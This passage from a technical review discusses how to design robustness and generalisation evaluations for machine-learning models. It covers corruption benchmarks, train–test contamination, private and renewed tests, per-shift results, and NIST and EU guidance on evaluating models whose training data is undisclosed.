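The company should choose P if dust is its main problem and Q if it can't predict the conditions. Q has the better average across all eleven, so a company whose main problem is dust would make the wrong choice if it relied on that average.

Many real tests lie between the two. The hospitals were new to Gao and colleagues' tumour model, but changes in stain colour were not. A useful report of such a result states whether the images, their source, or the kind of change was new.

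This also suggests a less strict exclusion rule. A developer who trains on fog can report the fog score as readiness and leave it out of the generalisation average. Two entrants may then leave out different shifts, so a fair comparison of their averages has to use only shifts that neither trained on.

### Different kinds of shift for development and testing

Mintun and colleagues propose treating corruption robustness as a second learning problem on top of ordinary classification, with the augmentations as its training set and the corruptions as its test set. Both sets are tiny, since several recipes combine only about ten basic operations and ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types. With so little data, standard practice in machine learning is to tune on one set and keep another for the final score. Mintun and colleagues therefore want development corruptions that differ from the test corruptions,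 both applied to the same ImageNet validation images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues point out that these resemble the main 15. A team that tunes its augmentation recipe on speckle noise will therefore tend to pick one that also does well on Gaussian noise.

A suite's designers could build a better split by starting with 40 corruptions, measuring how each one changes a trained network's features, and grouping those with similar effects. They would then assign whole groups to development or to testing. If they assigned individual corruptions at random, Gaussian noise might end up in development and shot noise in testing, and tuning on the first would also prepare a model for the second.

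The main evidence for this design is that the ranking of augmentation recipes changed when Mintun and colleagues tested them on dissimilar corruptions. Measuring the distances is quick, but inventing corruptions that are both new and recognisable takes longer, and the same researchers built 30 to get ten they could keep. Their distance measure can also miss a resemblance, as it did with impulse noise and the blue noise sample corruption, so people should check the groups before accepting them.

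A harder problem is that the most unusual corruptions may have little to do with real use. Cameras rarely add sparkles to a picture, for example. Mintun and colleagues suggest looking for synthetic transforms that are as close as possible to corruptions in real photographs. Designers of a suite could do this first to find realistic candidates, then divide those into groups that differ from one another. Nobody in the studies described here has tried combining the two steps.

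Publishing the test corruptions also makes them less useful as a test of robustness to unseen corruptions, because developers can then choose an augmentation recipe that does well on them. ImageNet-C-bar has been public since 2021, and Siedel and colleagues already report results on versions of it.

### Withheld and renewed tests

Keeping a test private slows this down. The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme of this kind that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in July 2026. Organisations contribute unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Taking part is voluntary. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from a single model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds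 of tests.

Withholding test data prevents a model from training on the test items, but not on similar data. A model trained on foggy images, for example, is already familiar with the kind of shift in a secret set of foggy photographs. A suite that aims to measure generalisation therefore has to withhold the kind of shift as well as the images. ARC-AGI's private tasks come closer to this because each one follows its own rule, although the format is public.

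NIST warns in its *FAQs* that users should not expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks, because the programme still covers few datasets and tasks. It expects that some generalisation may become possible once the programme covers many.

Private tests are expensive to run because someone has to store the data securely, run every model, and replace the test when repeated use makes it unreliable. Outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, and they have to trust that the organisation has no stake in the result. Publishing everything except the test items (the construction method, some examples and the scoring program) would partly address these concerns.

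Private tests also leak information through their scores. Suppose a developer submits 50 versions of a model that are all equally good, and chance typically moves each score by 1 point. The best of the 50 will on average score about 2.2 points above its true level. By picking that version, the developer tunes on the hidden test without seeing any of its items. Limiting submissions reduces the problem.

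Another option is to create new shifts for each round. Scores from different rounds are then hard to compare, because one round may be easier than another. Rerunning an old reference model in each round helps. In a hypothetical example, model A scores 60% in one round and model B scores 64% in the next, but the reference model rises from 50% to 57%. A led the reference by 10 points and B leads it by 7, so B's higher score probably comes from an easier test. This works only if the new shifts are about as hard for the reference model as for other models.

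### Results for each shift

Separate results show where a gain came from, which an average hides. Mintun and colleagues conclude that a single benchmark and an aggregate score are probably not enough to judge robustness to unknown corruptions. Publishing the separate results takes almost no extra work, since every suite has to calculate them anyway.

The drawback is that a longer list of results is more likely to include a false positive. Suppose an augmentation has no effect, but each of 15 corruptions has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant effect. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54%. An author could then report that the method is especially effective against one corruption, such as frost, when it is not.

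Choosing the main summary before seeing any results avoids most of this. The mean over all shifts suits someone interested in typical performance, and the worst result suits someone worried about accidents. The results for each shift can then help explain the summary without replacing it.

### How many kinds of shift does a suite need?

Even an honest average depends on which corruptions went into it. AugMix's gains over the baseline on the ten ImageNet-C-bar corruptions, in points, were

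$$25.4,\ -0.5,\ 3.3,\ 8.4,\ 11.6,\ -1.3,\ 1.9,\ 0.1,\ 0.3,\ 3.6$$

The mean is 5.3 points and the standard deviation, $s$, is 8.2. If the ten were a random sample from a large pool of corruptions, the standard error of the mean would be

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{8.2}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 2.6$$

Another ten corruptions from the same pool could easily give a mean gain of 3 points or 8. To reduce the standard error to 1 point, a suite would need $(8.2/1)^2$, or about 67, corruption types.

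This is only an illustration, because Mintun and colleagues chose their corruptions to be unlike ImageNet-C instead of sampling them at random. The figure of 67 also depends heavily on the 25.4-point gain on blue noise sample. Without that corruption, the mean gain falls to 3.0 points, the standard deviation to 4.3, and the required number of corruptions to about 19. Ten corruptions are too few to estimate the required number well.

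AugMix's average error on this test had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points over five runs, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of corruptions, and training more networks would do little to reduce it.

The same reasoning applies to AutoAugment's 0.9-point lead over Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C-bar. The lead is probably real for these ten corruptions. But the differences on individual corruptions range from 5.8 points in AutoAugment's favour to 4.4 against, and the standard error across corruptions is about 1.3 points, so we can't tell which recipe would be ahead on another ten. A suite would need about 90 corruption types for a lead of this size to be twice its standard error.

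NIST AI 800-3 makes a similar distinction for language models. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is its accuracy over the larger population of similar questions. Robustness scores need the same distinction for kinds of shift. Many papers measure robustness to a fixed set of shifts but discuss robustness to the larger population of similar shifts.

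Adding near-copies of existing corruptions would not solve the problem. Suppose a suite has $n$ types in families of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between gains within a family. The suite then gives about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent types. With 60 types in families of three and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is only 30.

A suite can make room for more corruption types by using fewer pictures of each. With 1,000 pictures per type, chance typically moves a model's error on one type by at most 1.6 percentage points. Averaged over 67 types with different pictures for each, the effect of chance falls to about 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty from the choice of types. A test with 67 types and 1,000 pictures each would therefore predict performance on new corruptions better than one with ten types and 50,000 pictures each,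 and it would be less than a seventh of the size. It is difficult, however, to think of 67 different corruptions that leave the pictures recognizable to people.

### Declaring the augmentation and measuring its similarity

A suite's organizers can also ask entrants to list every augmentation they used, with its probability and strength, and then measure how close each recipe comes to each test shift. Readers would see a high score on motion blur next to a note that the recipe produces a very similar effect. Mintun and colleagues argue that similar augmentations deserve the same care as identical ones, but the usual exclusion rule covers only identical ones.

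Minimal sample distance (MSD) could supply the measurement. Its original form needs about 10 million augmented images for each augmentation recipe, less than a tenth of the number processed in a 100-epoch ImageNet training run. The same images can be reused for every test shift.

MSD predicts errors well enough to justify putting a warning label on a result, but not well enough to correct it. For example, it can't show that 4 points of a recipe's 9-point gain came from similarity. It also doesn't cover everything that can make a model more robust. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that it misses style transfer, for instance. MSD has no obvious way to handle Mixup's blended labels or training on a billion web images.

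Declarations also rely on entrants' honesty. An entrant might describe the final training run and leave out an earlier one that used other augmentations. Asking for the training code along with the description would make such omissions harder and add little work for open research.

### A fixed recipe beside an open one

A suite could test whether a new architecture is better by requiring every entrant to use the same data and augmentation. A second track would compare finished systems by letting entrants train however they like.

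The case for a fixed track comes from comparisons whose results changed when researchers matched the training recipes. A transformer's lead over a ResNet-50 under patch attacks disappeared, and DomainBed's specialised algorithms did little or no better than plain training. But these are single studies, and they don't show how a permanent two-track competition would work.

A shared recipe can still favour one method over another, as it can when transformers are compared with convolutional networks. Two or three fixed recipes would be safer than one, but each extra recipe adds a training run for every entrant.

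Evaluators face a similar choice with prompts for language models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to score every model's answers in the same way, but to decide whether to give every model the same prompt based on the evaluation's goal. Evaluators who want to learn what a model can do will learn little from a prompt that suits it badly. By the same logic, a suite's tests and scoring should be identical in both tracks, and only the training should differ.

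Comparing an entrant's scores on the two tracks also helps explain its results. If a method leads by 5 points in the open track but has no lead in the fixed one, its open-track lead probably comes from its training.

### Testing a method on several recipes

Someone proposing a new OOD detector or loss can test it on models trained in several ways. The best evidence for this design is Krumpl and colleagues' finding that a detector's results depend heavily on how the classifier was trained.

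Testing detectors with several augmentation recipes takes little compute, because they work on trained models that anyone can download. A new loss or architecture needs a new training run for each test. Testing three recipes with and without the method, repeated three times each, takes 18 runs. That takes little compute on CIFAR-10 but is infeasible for a large model.

Separate results for each augmentation recipe are also less tidy than a single score, but they are more useful. If a method gains 3 points with light augmentation, gains half a point with AugMix and loses 1 point with CutMix, the average gain is 0.8 points, but that average is for a mixture of recipes that nobody uses. From the separate results, a reader who trains with CutMix can see that the method is not worth adopting. A researcher could still choose three recipes that make the method look good, so it helps to fix the recipes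 in the suite.

### Equal exposure before the test

The remaining option is to train every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed most of the newer language models' lead this way. This design removes differences in exposure more directly than the others described here, and it works even when nobody knows what the models were trained on before.

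Giving every model extra training, however, changes what the score measures. The score then describes the retrained model rather than the one people can use. The shift is also no longer new to any of the models. Training every model on LAION-C's distortions, for example, would show which ones learn those distortions best rather than how well they handle distortions they haven't been trained on.

Giving every model the same extra training may not equalize their exposure to a task. A model that has already seen millions of similar examples starts ahead, and the extra training closes the gap only if more examples stop helping. This seems to have happened with multiple-choice questions, where the newer models gained little from the extra training, but it may not happen with other tasks.

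Equal practice is therefore a good way to compare models' underlying knowledge or ability to learn, but it measures generalisation poorly. It also works only if the evaluator can train every model in the comparison.

### Official guidance on overlap between training and test data

Official guidance says that training on test material can raise scores, but it is mostly about language models and contains little on how to design a suite. The Network published the clearest statement in July 2026. In it, the Network tells evaluators to consider contamination risk and says that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or formats may score higher than they would on unseen data. Keeping questions or answers private can reduce the risk, it says, but a private set of multiple-choice questions still has a familiar format.

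The same guidance recommends splitting the test data into a handful of items for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result, with no item in more than one set. The percentages are a rule of thumb. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to find out what a model can do, and the Network calls doing this on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The split makes the final score less precise. If the final set is a quarter of a 500-question test, or 125 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 on the full test.

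This split resembles Mintun and colleagues' proposal but protects less. Its two sides must contain different items, but those items can be similar, so a question and its close paraphrase could be on opposite sides. It also controls only what the evaluator does after training, not what the developer trained on. The Network's guidance is for people who run existing tests on language models, and it excludes advice on building new tests.

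The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a NIST draft on the same subject. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The announcement lists validity, transparency and reproducibility as aims and does not mention overlap between training and test data.

NIST distinguishes training data contamination, in which the model has trained on the benchmark, from solution contamination, in which an AI agent finds the answer during the test, for example by looking up how programmers fixed the same bug. Evaluators can prevent most solution contamination by cutting off internet access, but they cannot undo training data contamination at test time.

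The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets broader standards. The Network notes that the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. One could argue that a contaminated test lacks validity, but the appendix on evaluations doesn't mention overlap between training and test data.

Developers who sign the code make two other commitments in that appendix that are relevant to exposure. They agree to give evaluation teams information that includes relevant training data and test sets, "as appropriate", and not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' express permission. Both commitments concern evaluations of systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks, and neither creates a general right to inspect a model's training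 data.

### Models with undisclosed training data

Outsiders can control how they test a general AI model, but they can't see its training data if the developer keeps it private. This rules out some evaluation designs and barely affects others.

| Design | What outsiders can do alone | What needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar, withheld or renewed tests | Write the tests and keep them private | A promise not to keep or train on the test inputs |
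| Results for each shift | Everything | Nothing |
| Declared data and measured similarity | Search public collections of web data | A description or a search of the private data |
| Fixed training recipe | Nothing | Training the model again |
| Several training recipes | Try a method on several public models | Versions of the private model trained in different ways |
| Equal practice | Train models with downloadable weights | Access to train a private model |

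Outsiders can also look for signs of exposure by writing a test in both a familiar and an unfamiliar form. A model trained heavily on the familiar form should do worse on the unfamiliar one. But the unfamiliar version may just be harder, as happened with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic.

An open model with known training data can serve as a control. Suppose a private model scores 90% on the familiar version and 78% on the unfamiliar one, while the control, which was trained on neither, scores 60% and 58%. Greater difficulty seems to explain about 2 points of the private model's 12-point drop, and exposure is one possible cause of the other 10. The estimate is rough because what is difficult for one model may not be difficult for the other. Several controls would be better than one, and someone would have to check that their training data contain neither version.

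Even a newly written test may resemble a model's training data. Because LAION is public, Li and colleagues could search it for pictures like the ones they were planning. When the training data is private, evaluators should say only that they know of no similar data.

Developers can do much more, since they can search their own data. The search has to look for similar meanings as well as matching text, because the usual filters miss most paraphrases. Sending the questions to a developer reveals the test, so the developer should search only after the final run, or the evaluators should do the search themselves on the developer's computers.

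Evaluators would learn more from such a search if it counted the close matches for each kind of task than if it gave a yes-or-no answer, because any large collection contains something related to almost any question. If the counts were reported next to the model's scores, evaluators could check whether the scores fall as matches become rarer. If the developer won't provide the counts, evaluators can still report the model's score on each kind of task, but they have no good basis for extending the results to other kinds of task.
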